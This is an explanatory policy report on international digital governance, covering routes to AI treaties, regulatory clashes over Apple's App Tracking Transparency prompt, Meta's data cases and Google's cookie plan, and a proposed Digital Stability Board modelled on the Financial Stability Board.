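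### Starting with other countries

Other governments could agree on rules first and hope that the two powers join. These governments' influence would come from their markets and their place in the chip supply chain, but many are cautious about using it. The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The United States is also organising the same countries around a different aim. Its Pax Silica initiative, which seeks to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. At that summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, then backed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September. They may see no contradiction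 between the two commitments, but they have not yet had to choose between them.

This route would look much more promising if chip-supplying countries made sales depend on safety tests, or if American and Chinese developers accepted a coalition's tests to keep their customers. Without such pressure, a coalition could still write common tests that the two countries might later adopt.

### Waiting for a crisis

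Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction untenable. They point to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led governments to create the Financial Stability Board and tighten rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. They treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning because the global response was disjointed. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise.

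They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, including red lines, and to decide in advance what would trigger them. National AI safety institutes would receive formal emergency powers. Chatham House suggests that states could write the texts first and leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty until later. That makes drafting easier, but it postpones the subjects on which the United States and China disagree, and a frightened government might become less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

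Crises also have a mixed record of producing binding law. WannaCry spread around the world without leading to a treaty. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and left its rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later negotiation. Countries responded separately to the smaller scandal over Grok's fake images in early 2026. After an AI disaster, Washington and Beijing might each blame the other's companies. If the disaster were a permanent loss of control over AI, governments would have no chance to negotiate afterwards.

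Evidence for the crisis route would include an agreed draft with clear triggers, and smaller incidents that led to joint action within weeks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. They moved that quickly partly because their diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. American and Chinese officials have not begun negotiating an equivalent text on frontier models.

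## Why are data, privacy, competition and consumer protection hard to regulate separately?

Most countries have one authority for privacy and another for competition, and some have a third for consumer protection. A single change to a phone or web browser can concern all of them, as happened with a prompt that Apple added to iPhones in 2021. The proposed Digital Stability Board is meant to address this problem, which is more routine than the race between the United States and China.

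### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone and iPad has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. A shoe shop can use it to learn that someone who saw its advertisement in a game later bought a pair in the shop's own app. Apps could read this code unless the user had switched it off, until Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency on 26 April 2021. Apps must now ask permission, through a prompt mostly in Apple's wording, to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user declines, the app does not receive the code.

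By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had agreed to tracking, according to a figure cited in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023). A later industry estimate put the average at 38% in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

The prompt seems to have protected people from fraud. It appeared on iPhones but not on Android phones, so Bian and colleagues could compare American neighbourhoods with different shares of iPhone users. For every 10 percentage points more iPhone users, complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator fell by an extra 6.1%. About 83% of those users had opted out of tracking, so complaints fell by about 7.3% for every 10 percentage points more people who opted out (6.1 ÷ 0.83). The fall was mainly in complaints about fraud that depends on personal data,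 such as identity theft. Complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the areas explains the result. The researchers estimate that the prompt reduced American fraud losses by about $274 million a year.

The same loss of data hurt businesses that advertised online. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* found that click-through rates fell by 37% for the Meta advertisements that the change affected most. Online sellers that depended heavily on Meta lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent ones, and smaller firms bore most of the loss.

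App developers coped better. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's App Store with Google's over 18 months. The number of apps on Apple's store fell but soon recovered, and user engagement and ratings barely changed. Both findings can be true, because a small shop looking for new customers may need targeted advertising more than the average app does. The competition authorities cared less about the size of the total loss than about whether Apple had spared itself.

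### The French and Italian fines

Apple's rule that apps must ask permission to track people covers only tracking across different companies. MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025) explains that Apple's own apps do not show the prompt because Apple does not track people across companies. But Apple has enough services to personalise advertisements with their data alone, and it asks permission for this through a separate prompt. The rule therefore hurts small publishers much more than it hurts Apple, even though it sounds neutral.

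France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 for abusing its dominant position. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's tracking prompt did not collect consent that was valid under French privacy law, so publishers had to show a second prompt, and users had to accept tracking twice but could refuse it once.

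Suppose half of all users would accept any single prompt. Apple, with its one prompt, would get consent from half of them. If users' answers to two prompts were independent, only a quarter would accept both (0.5²). In practice, someone who agrees once will probably agree again, so the real gap is smaller, but a second prompt can only reduce the number who agree.

The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, had separately fined Apple for not asking users of its own apps for consent. It also advised the competition authority that a "marginal improvement" to the prompt would make it legally sufficient without weakening users' protection. Without this advice, the competition authority would have had to guess whether a fairer prompt would protect privacy less.

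The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached much the same conclusion on 22 December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It held that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Competition Authority fines Big Tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, the case began with a complaint from Meta, so Apple's opponents included one of the world's largest advertising companies as well as small publishers.

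Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, which it said disregarded important privacy protections, according to AppleInsider's *Italy fines Apple $115 million over App Tracking Transparency*. A month earlier, it had blamed the "data tracking industry" for the complaints and warned that pressure could force it to withdraw the feature, as MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025) reported. If it had, every European iPhone user would have lost the protection over a dispute about how the prompt treated advertisers.

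### A new prompt for Germany and Poland

In August 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, accepted a redesign from Apple instead of imposing a fine. It closed its case after Apple offered commitments that bind it for seven years, without admitting that it had broken the law. According to PPC Land, Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", give publishers up to 4,000 characters instead of a sentence or two to explain why they want the data, and let them merge the two consent requests into one prompt or keep them separate. The changes are due by about mid-December 2026 and will apply in almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

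This competition remedy, which changes Apple's tracking prompt, could weaken privacy. According to *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026), users can expect longer and more complicated requests. Apple told Reuters that the German privacy authorities shared its view that the old prompt was clear and effective. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was a free and informed decision, not a higher rate of consent. If consent rises sharply after the change, it will be hard to tell whether people are choosing more freely or being persuaded by 4,000 characters of text.

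The German advertising federation ZAW (2026) was not satisfied either, saying the outcome had weaknesses as well as strengths and gave affected companies a substantial basis for claiming damages.

Poland's authority, UOKiK, enforces both competition and consumer law, so it could examine how Apple's tracking prompt affected users as well as rivals. It suspected that Apple might have misled people about how much privacy they had while gaining an advantage over independent publishers. In October 2026 it bound Apple to commitments similar to the German ones. They include neutral wording and an independent liaison officer for publishers' complaints, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

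### Can a competition authority apply privacy law?

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining people's Facebook data with data from other websites and apps unless they gave separate consent. It argued that a dominant social network was imposing unfair terms on its users, and it judged those terms by the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Meta, whose main privacy regulator was in Ireland, replied that a competition authority had no power to apply that law.

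On 4 July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected Meta's argument and ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR while examining an abuse of dominance (CJEU press release, 2023). The competition authority does not replace the privacy regulator or enforce the GDPR itself (Taylor Wessing, *ECJ decision in the Facebook case*, 2023).

The competition authority must first check whether a privacy regulator or the court has already ruled on the conduct. If one has, the authority cannot contradict that ruling, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is unsure, it must consult the privacy regulator. It may continue if the regulator has no objection or does not answer within a reasonable time.

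The court also held that a company's dominance helps determine whether its users consented freely, though dominance alone does not make their consent invalid. Privacy regulators therefore have to consider market power, just as competition authorities have to consider privacy.

Meta introduced new controls over how it combines data and withdrew its appeal in October 2024, more than five years after the original order. The judgment gives little practical guidance on how authorities should work together and does not, for example, define a reasonable time. *The Meta Platform Case* (Parona, 2024) describes procedures for cooperation between authorities as the missing step.

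### Google's abandoned cookie plan

Third-party cookies are small files that a company other than the website's owner can store in a visitor's browser. An advertising firm with code on a thousand websites can use them to recognise the same person on each site. In 2020 Google announced that it would remove these cookies from its Chrome browser within two years and replace them with tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

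This would have reduced tracking, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that Google would cut off its rivals' data while keeping its own. Rivals would also have had to rely on tools that Google designed. The CMA was also concerned that Chrome users would have too little choice over how their data was used in advertising (CMA, 2025). In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google to consult other companies, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and involve both the CMA and the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in the design.

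In July 2024 Google decided instead to keep the cookies and ask users whether to restrict them. The ICO was "disappointed", according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt too. The CMA ended the commitments on 17 October 2025 because Google had abandoned the plan that threatened competition. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected, partly because Google might change its mind again.

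Rivals kept their data, but Chrome users did not get the promised privacy protection. Google made the decision, and tests had suggested that publishers would earn much less with its new tools than with cookies, so the CMA was not solely responsible. Neither regulator could secure both competition and privacy. The CMA could stop Google from removing cookies unfairly but had no competition grounds for forcing their removal. The ICO could enforce the rules on consent, which did not require browsers to block cookies for everyone.

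### Why the fields collide

Privacy law often restricts companies from sharing personal data, while competition authorities sometimes want them to share more of it so that smaller firms can compete. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, requires Google to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising personal information. Removing more detail better protects the people who searched, but it also reduces what rivals can learn. Somebody has to decide how much to remove, and an authority responsible for only one of these aims will tend to decide badly.

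Different authorities may also judge the same conduct under different laws. In November 2023 Meta told European users to pay for a subscription or accept personalised advertising. The following April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said large platforms could rarely obtain valid consent this way. In July consumer authorities warned that Meta might be misleading people. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the practice under the Digital Markets Act. These conclusions were compatible, but a company that satisfied one authority could not assume it had satisfied the others.

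Some problems fall outside every authority's powers, as Google's cookies did. In *The role of international policymaking and cooperation*, Fay (2020) attributes such gaps in general to governments making decisions through separate ministries, such as health and finance, while digital technologies affect all of these policy areas at once. Fay, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposed the Digital Stability Board as a remedy.

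### AI training data

In 2025 Meta planned to train AI models on the public posts of its adult European users unless they objected. A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest under the GDPR.

The association also relied on the DMA, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set was not a combination under the DMA, because Meta was not linking the data of any particular person. It noted that this point had no established case law, and that the case was too urgent for it to cooperate with the European Commission, which enforces the DMA.

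This was one preliminary ruling, so it settles little outside Germany. But a consumer group had raised privacy and market power together, and the judges had to address both without help from the authority that knew the DMA best. They did not have to decide whether years of exclusive access to people's posts give Meta an unfair lead over new AI companies. Making Meta share the posts would reduce any such lead but give more companies access to people's personal data.

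### How authorities coordinate now

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020, brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, which publish joint plans and research. For a year from April 2024, the forum also ran a trial service in which a company could ask a question about a new product and get one informal answer from all the relevant regulators. Such a service is valuable to small firms that cannot afford separate legal advice for each regulator. But the forum has no legal powers of its own and cannot settle disagreements between its members.

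In the EU, a group of up to 30 representatives of European privacy, competition, consumer protection, telecoms and media bodies advises the Commission on the DMA. The Commission and the data protection board have also been writing joint guidelines on how the DMA fits with the GDPR. They received more than 100 public submissions but had still not finished the guidelines in August 2026, according to PPC Land. The finished guidelines should at least give large platforms a single official explanation of what valid consent requires under both laws.

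Worldwide, each field has its own network of regulators:

| Network | Field | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Global Privacy Assembly | Privacy | More than 130 authorities |
| International Competition Network | Competition | More than 130 authorities |
| International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network | Consumer protection | Authorities from more than 70 countries |

These networks are good at spreading methods and helping officials find their counterparts abroad. They sometimes work across fields too, as in early 2024, when the consumer network and a separate group of privacy enforcers coordinated checks for manipulative design. The privacy enforcers found at least one example on 97% of the roughly 1,000 websites and apps they examined, and the consumer authorities found at least one on 76% of 642. But neither network could order a company to change anything.

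In the Apple cases, nobody was responsible for reconciling privacy authorities' advice across countries or for involving regulators outside Europe. The Bundeskartellamt exchanged views with other competition authorities through a European network and consulted two German privacy authorities. In France, the CNIL had advised that a small change would not leave users worse off, whereas the German privacy authorities, by Apple's account, thought the existing prompt worked well. The OECD brings together officials from all these fields, and Britain's forum exchanges experience with similar groups abroad, but neither helps authorities agree on a remedy in an ongoing case.

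### The case for overlap

Some officials see an advantage in having several authorities. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, told Euronews (2023) that the Meta judgment was particularly important because it showed that more than one body can act. The German authority investigated Facebook's data practices even though the company's main privacy regulator was in another country, and it might never have started if it had needed that regulator's permission.

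Suppose two authorities each have an independent 40% chance of acting against a harmful practice. The chance of action is 64% (1 − 0.6²) if either can act alone and 16% (0.4²) if both must agree. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a useful change, the chance that it is blocked is 19% if either can act alone and 1% if both must agree. Overlapping authority therefore appeals most to people who think regulators usually do too little.

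A coordinator that worked by consensus could give the most cautious regulator a veto, and companies would have only one body to lobby. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* makes a related criticism of the Commission, the sole enforcer of the DMA, accusing it of preferring "behind-closed-doors agreements" with large platforms to decisions that others can challenge in court. An advisory coordinator would have less power to make such deals, but it could still press a strong regulator to wait.

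Combining the fields in one agency would not remove the difficulty either, because the agency would still have to prove each case under a separate law. The US Federal Trade Commission handles competition, consumer protection and much of privacy enforcement. It obtained a $5 billion privacy penalty from Facebook in 2019, but a court dismissed its competition case against Meta in November 2025.

Handling these overlaps also takes staff that many authorities do not have. *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads*, by Das, Piddo and Ancel, summarises a 2025 conference at which regulators and researchers complained of fragmented oversight and too few resources. An authority with few specialists may do better to use another's findings than to repeat the investigation. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Meta case allows this, and requires a competition authority to consult the privacy regulator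 but not to wait indefinitely for an answer.

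## How would a Digital Stability Board work, and could it be set up?

The Digital Stability Board is still a proposal. By early December 2026, no government had formally adopted it, and the G20, which most versions expect to create the board, had not done so. The board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which helps national authorities agree on financial standards and then checks whether they have adopted them.

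### Three versions of the proposal

Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, first proposed the board in an essay in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019). He thought the large platforms resembled the banks before 2008, because in both cases a few huge companies operated across borders under light national rules. The board would coordinate standards and policies on data, AI, competition, social media content and election integrity. It would also look for new risks and pass its findings to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It would start by listing everything other organisations were already doing, so that members could see gaps and contradictions.

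Fay wanted to launch the board through the International Grand Committee, in which parliamentarians from 11 countries with more than 400 million citizens had been investigating disinformation. Although parliamentarians can question a company's executives in public, they cannot commit their governments or regulators to anything.

Two years later, Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, proposed the idea to the G20 instead. They added an annual meeting to set objectives, a yearly report on digital risks, and trials of new rules under regulators' supervision. The board would monitor whether countries followed its standards, and platforms would undergo peer review. The board would start with a working group on technical and governance standards for data.

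Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and Bruno Liebhaberg led work on a third version of the proposal for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022) calls for rules to converge where possible and for ways to live with the differences that remain. The board it proposes would mainly monitor developments and suggest options.

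| | Fay (2019) | Fay and Medhora (2021) | Lamy and Liebhaberg (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Coordinate standards and policies; assess risks | The same, plus monitor adoption and test new rules | Monitor companies, technology and regulation; outline priorities and options |
| Who takes part | Officials from the first countries to join, then any country | A plenary that meets at least once a year | Governments, regulators, industry, think tanks and non-governmental organisations |
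| Industry and civil society | Join working groups | Join working groups and plenary discussions | Sit on the board |
| Reports to | No outside body, though world leaders would give it a mandate | G20 | G20 |

The versions differ most in how directly companies would take part in decisions. Under Fay's original plan, officials would set the objectives, and platforms would contribute through working groups. In the CERRE version, industry representatives would sit on the board itself. They know things that regulators do not, but a company could then influence how the board assesses that company's conduct. Fay's funding plan carries a similar risk because it combines contributions from member countries with voluntary donations and does not rule out donations from platforms.

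Proposals for the board make developing countries a priority but leave their role vague. Fay and Medhora point out that most people live outside the American, European and Chinese digital spheres and have little say over the rules made there. According to an article published by ORF, an Indian think tank, the board would represent them. But if the G20 created and directed the board, most poorer countries would have no vote unless the board's membership were much wider than the G20's.

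### How the Financial Stability Board works

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Fay and Medhora describe the forum as a "talk shop" whose recommendations nobody had to follow. In April 2009 the G20 turned it into the FSB, with more members, a steering committee and a larger permanent staff in Basel.

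In 2019, Fay counted 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board's plenary, plus six from international financial institutions and eight from standard-setting and similar bodies. They come from finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Banks and campaigners can comment on drafts but have no seats, and the CERRE version differs on this point. The plenary decides by consensus, and the board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

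The FSB's members first look for weaknesses that could spread from one country to others. They then agree on a policy and usually ask a specialist body to write the detailed standard. For banks, this body is the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors have worked together since 1974. Finally, national authorities put the standard into their own law, and other members review how well they have done it.

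FSB members have promised to accept these reviews and to undergo regular assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank. A government that ignores a standard breaks no treaty, but it may have to explain itself to other members in a published report, and investors may charge its banks more to borrow. Foreign regulators can also restrict a bank's branches in their countries if they distrust its supervision at home.

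### From Lehman Brothers to a capital surcharge

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Its failure spread losses and panic around the world, and governments rescued other institutions because they feared the same result. Large banks could therefore take risks expecting taxpayers to save them.

In September 2009 the G20 asked the FSB to propose remedies, including extra capital requirements, by October 2010. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The FSB delivered a framework on time, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Seoul that November. The Basel Committee worked out how much extra capital to require and published the standard in November 2011, the same month the FSB named the first 29 banks the standard would cover.

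The Basel Committee's method compares each bank with a worldwide sample of large banks in five categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. Each category counts for a fifth of the total, and each is based on one or more indicators. For each indicator:

score = bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample × 10,000

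The final score determines the surcharge, which is a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk:

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

A bank with 4% of the sample's total in every category would score 400 and face a surcharge of 2%. If its risk-weighted assets were $1 trillion, it would need $20 billion on top of the $70 billion that the ordinary Basel rules require. No bank was in the highest group when the FSB updated the list in November 2025. The empty group is meant to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

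None of this was binding on banks until governments made it law. The European Union did so in a 2013 directive. In July 2015 the US Federal Reserve adopted a stricter version, with estimated surcharges of up to 4.5%. The requirement took effect in stages from January 2016 to January 2019. In 2016 the Basel Committee reviewed the rules in China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, then home to all the banks on the list, and found that all five complied.

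So the standard, which had no legal force itself, had become law in every country where it mattered most. The Basel Committee wrote it in about two years, but it was not fully applied until more than nine years after the G20 asked for it.

### Where the model falls short

In 2021, the FSB evaluated its reforms of the largest banks. It found that the banks' capital ratios had doubled since 2011 and that the benefits of the reforms exceeded the costs, but that obstacles to closing a failing bank safely remained. The FSB was judging its own work, and the reforms faced a real test in 2023.

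Credit Suisse was on the list and had more capital than the rules required, even with the surcharge. Its customers still lost trust in the bank and rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had an internationally agreed plan for winding up the bank without a rescue, but they chose to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS, supported by public guarantees.

Countries also adopt the FSB's standards unevenly. In February 2025 Klaas Knot, then its chair, called for a renewed focus on implementation. An FSB peer review that October found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had applied its recommendations on crypto-assets. There have also been long delays in adopting the final part of the Basel bank rules, agreed in 2017. The United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025, and the EU postponed one part of its own version to avoid putting European banks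 at a disadvantage.

Cross-border payments are probably the closest parallel to digital policy, since progress depends on private companies and several kinds of regulator. The G20 wanted 75% of retail payments between countries to arrive within an hour by the end of 2027. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) said the world was unlikely to meet the G20's targets on time. The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) attributes further progress to national implementation and cooperation with the private sector, neither of which the FSB can compel.

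Rules for one type of company can also push business towards other types. Investment funds, insurers and other non-bank firms now hold about half of the world's financial assets, and central banks had to intervene in March 2020 when some of the markets they trade in seized up. If a digital board wrote rules only for social networks, people might similarly move to messaging apps or AI assistants.

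### Moving a user's data between platforms

Suppose Ana, a photographer in Brazil, wants to leave a social network she has used for ten years. She has 8,000 photos, her messages and 300 contacts there. Brazilian law gives her a right to take her data elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law has done for Europeans since 2018. But if the new network cannot read the files, or the old one leaves out her contacts, she may decide to stay.

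In his introduction to the CIGI collection, Taylor Owen lists this right, known as data portability, among the subjects that need international collaboration. Fay and Medhora include it among the standards their first working group would consider. Under their plan, the board could deal with it in six steps.

1. **Find the weakness.** A working group would ask platforms how many people request a transfer, how many complete it, and where the others give up. Fay and Medhora expect companies to resist giving access to data of this kind.
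2. **Assign the work.** The International Organization for Standardization and its partner for electrical standards already have a joint committee on information technology, which could define the file format. Privacy regulators would deal with the contacts, and competition authorities would decide which companies are large enough to need a strict duty.
3. **Write the standard.** It could set a common format, a check that the request really comes from Ana, and a deadline of perhaps 24 hours.
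4. **Test it.** Regulators in a few countries could run a supervised trial with volunteers before anyone wrote the standard into law.
5. **Adopt it.** The plenary would publish the standard, and each member would apply it through its own laws, with some room for national differences.
6. **Review it.** Other members would check each country's law and the platforms' results, and the board would report to the G20.

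The common format would save a lot of work. If ten networks each had to read files from the other nine, they would need 90 converters. With a shared format, each network would need one tool to export and one to import, or 20 in total.

Ana's contacts are harder to handle because her friends have not agreed to the transfer. A privacy regulator might want to leave them out, while a competition authority would want to include them, since few people join a network where they know nobody. One compromise is to turn each phone number into a code, so that the new network recognises only the friends who already use it. But a computer can reverse the codes by trying every possible phone number, so the companies would need a stronger cryptographic method that reveals only the matches.

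Much of the engineering could come from existing projects. In 2018, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter began a joint project on transferring data. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to offer continuous transfers. The board would add an agreed rule about other people's data and publish a comparison of the results. If 80% of transfers from one network succeeded but only 30% from another, regulators would know to investigate the second.

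The last two steps are the weakest. A country could apply the standard but let companies omit contacts, and no one could overrule that country. If the process took as long as the capital surcharge did, Ana would wait about nine years for her new rights.

### Was finance an easier case?

The FSB acquired its powers during a financial crisis that hit every large economy at once. Finance ministers had just committed public money to rescue their banks, so they had a direct interest in how well other countries supervised theirs. Digital harms are mostly smaller, and they fall on different people at different times. Fay argued in The Irish Times' *Global tech could be regulated like global banks* that misuse of the information platforms collect could make the harm of the financial crisis "pale in comparison". Two years later, he and Medhora presented the pandemic as the moment for reform, modelled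 on the economic institutions that governments founded at Bretton Woods in 1944. Governments did not respond as they had in 2009, which suggests that warnings about risk are less likely to make them act than a loss they all share.

Central bankers also broadly agreed that banks should be able to absorb losses, even when they disagreed about how much capital this required. The United States, the EU and China, by contrast, disagree about the purpose of digital rules. Fay and Medhora describe an American system built around private companies, a European one built around individual rights and limits on market power, and a Chinese one in which data must stay in the country. They argue that common standards can leave room for national variation. That seems feasible for file formats, but it is much less plausible for political speech, because what one government calls misinformation another may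 consider legitimate opposition.

The proponents have a better reply to the claim that finance was simple. CIGI's essay points out that central banks, securities regulators and insurance supervisors also had different mandates and cultures, and that the FSB completed major reforms even though the industry complained about costs throughout. But most of those authorities already had the legal power to inspect firms and obtain confidential records. Fay and Medhora argue that access to platforms' data and algorithms would be no different in principle, and the law has since moved towards their view. Since October 2025, the EU has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms.

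Finance also had a small number of recognised bodies ready to write the standards. The digital field has a great many organisations, with little order among them. Michel Girard, another contributor to the CIGI collection, writes that about 60% of technical standards in information and communications came from industry consortia rather than traditional standards organisations. He thinks this makes a coordinating board more necessary, which is true, but it also makes the board's job harder. The FSB could give the surcharge to one committee, whereas even Ana's transfer needs at least three kinds of specialist.

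A narrower board would therefore fit the analogy better. Owen separates subjects that governments can handle nationally, such as content moderation, from those that need joint standards. Fay's mandate covers both. A board that left out speech and elections would appeal less to people worried about disinformation, but it would avoid the subjects its members were least likely to agree on.

### Official support

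The strongest claim of government backing comes from the proponents. According to CERRE's *Global Digital Governance* (2023), India's G20 presidency supported the idea, by then called a Global Digital Board, and had decided to help develop it in time for Brazil's presidency in 2024. CERRE also reported that Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had endorsed its activities as extremely necessary. CERRE's *‘Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems’* (2022) records that Lamy and Liebhaberg presented their report to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in November 2022.

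Despite interest at this level, G20 leaders did not create a Digital Stability Board at their summits in New Delhi in 2023 or Rio de Janeiro in 2024. One difficulty is that each presidency brings its own priorities. Policy Innovation Lab's *Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026) describes a shift from digital skills and recovery under Indonesia to structured frameworks under India, then to social justice and human rights under Brazil. A new institution needs support from several successive presidencies, which nobody has secured.

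Some of the signs that encouraged Fay and Medhora in 2021 have also faded. They cited the G20's work on a global system for taxing digital companies. One part of that plan, which would have given countries a share of the largest companies' profits, needed a treaty that governments never opened for signature. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States.

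### The G20 under the American presidency

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to argue for lighter regulation. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September and agreed on the Carolina Principles for emerging technologies. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the principles recommend using each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and new regulation only for really new problems. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios gave drone deliveries as an example, because aviation rules did not anticipate them.

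Kratsios also said that adopting the principles would not mean harmonising countries' legal systems or standardising their regulators, according to Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026). A Digital Stability Board would push countries towards both, though it would not need to achieve either completely. One small area of overlap is standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists AI standards among the six subjects on which ministers agreed, and Fay and Medhora wanted to begin with standards.

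The G20 is in a poor position to found an institution. Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* reports that the agenda was reduced to four working groups and that the United States excluded South Africa, a founding member, from a year of meetings. China objected to parts of the finance ministers' statement, and trade ministers could not agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. But the innovation and energy meetings ended in consensus, so the G20 can still agree on texts that require little of its members.

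G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States did not invite the IMF or the World Bank, according to *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* (Zachioti, 2026). Fay and Medhora had wanted to use these two institutions' country assessments to help monitor the board's standards. In July, unnamed sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) suggested that the summit would serve mostly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

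Trade disputes add to the difficulty, because a government that adopted a new international standard for platforms could reasonably expect retaliation if Washington disliked it. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American technology companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content, from entering the United States.

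American companies might take a different view from their government. At CERRE's event in 2023, Alex Rogers of the chip designer Qualcomm stressed how useful global standards are to companies. A platform that faces different portability rules in Brazil, Britain and the EU might prefer one agreed set, even a demanding one. But it might also prefer to have the White House oppose the rules in all three places.

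### Have other bodies taken over the work?

Since 2022 most of the political interest in global digital rules has shifted to AI, and so has the comparison with finance. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argued that authorities should guard against AI risks as the FSB and IMF guard against financial ones. Eurasia Group's proposals included a Geotechnology Stability Board, which also borrows from the FSB. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American-led standards body, modelled on FINRA, that would examine frontier models before release, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA supervises American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, so its powers go well beyond the FSB's.

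The FSB has also begun to deal with AI. In a letter of 31 August, its current chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about frontier models and the cyberattacks they could enable, and asked authorities to support the safe release of such models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, 2026). The FSB's reports to the G20 during the year covered AI, stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) and ways to modernise financial rules (Wood, *Q&A*, 2026). The FSB can protect banks from a dangerous model, but it has no mandate over the model's effects on social network users.

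| Job in the 2021 proposal | Who does part of it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate standards | Technical standards bodies | A link to privacy and competition law |
| Monitor adoption | The OECD, for its own principles | Peer review of platforms |
| Assess risks | The UN's scientific panel, for AI; the FSB, for finance | A regular assessment of the digital economy as a whole |
| Test new rules | National regulators | Joint trials across borders |

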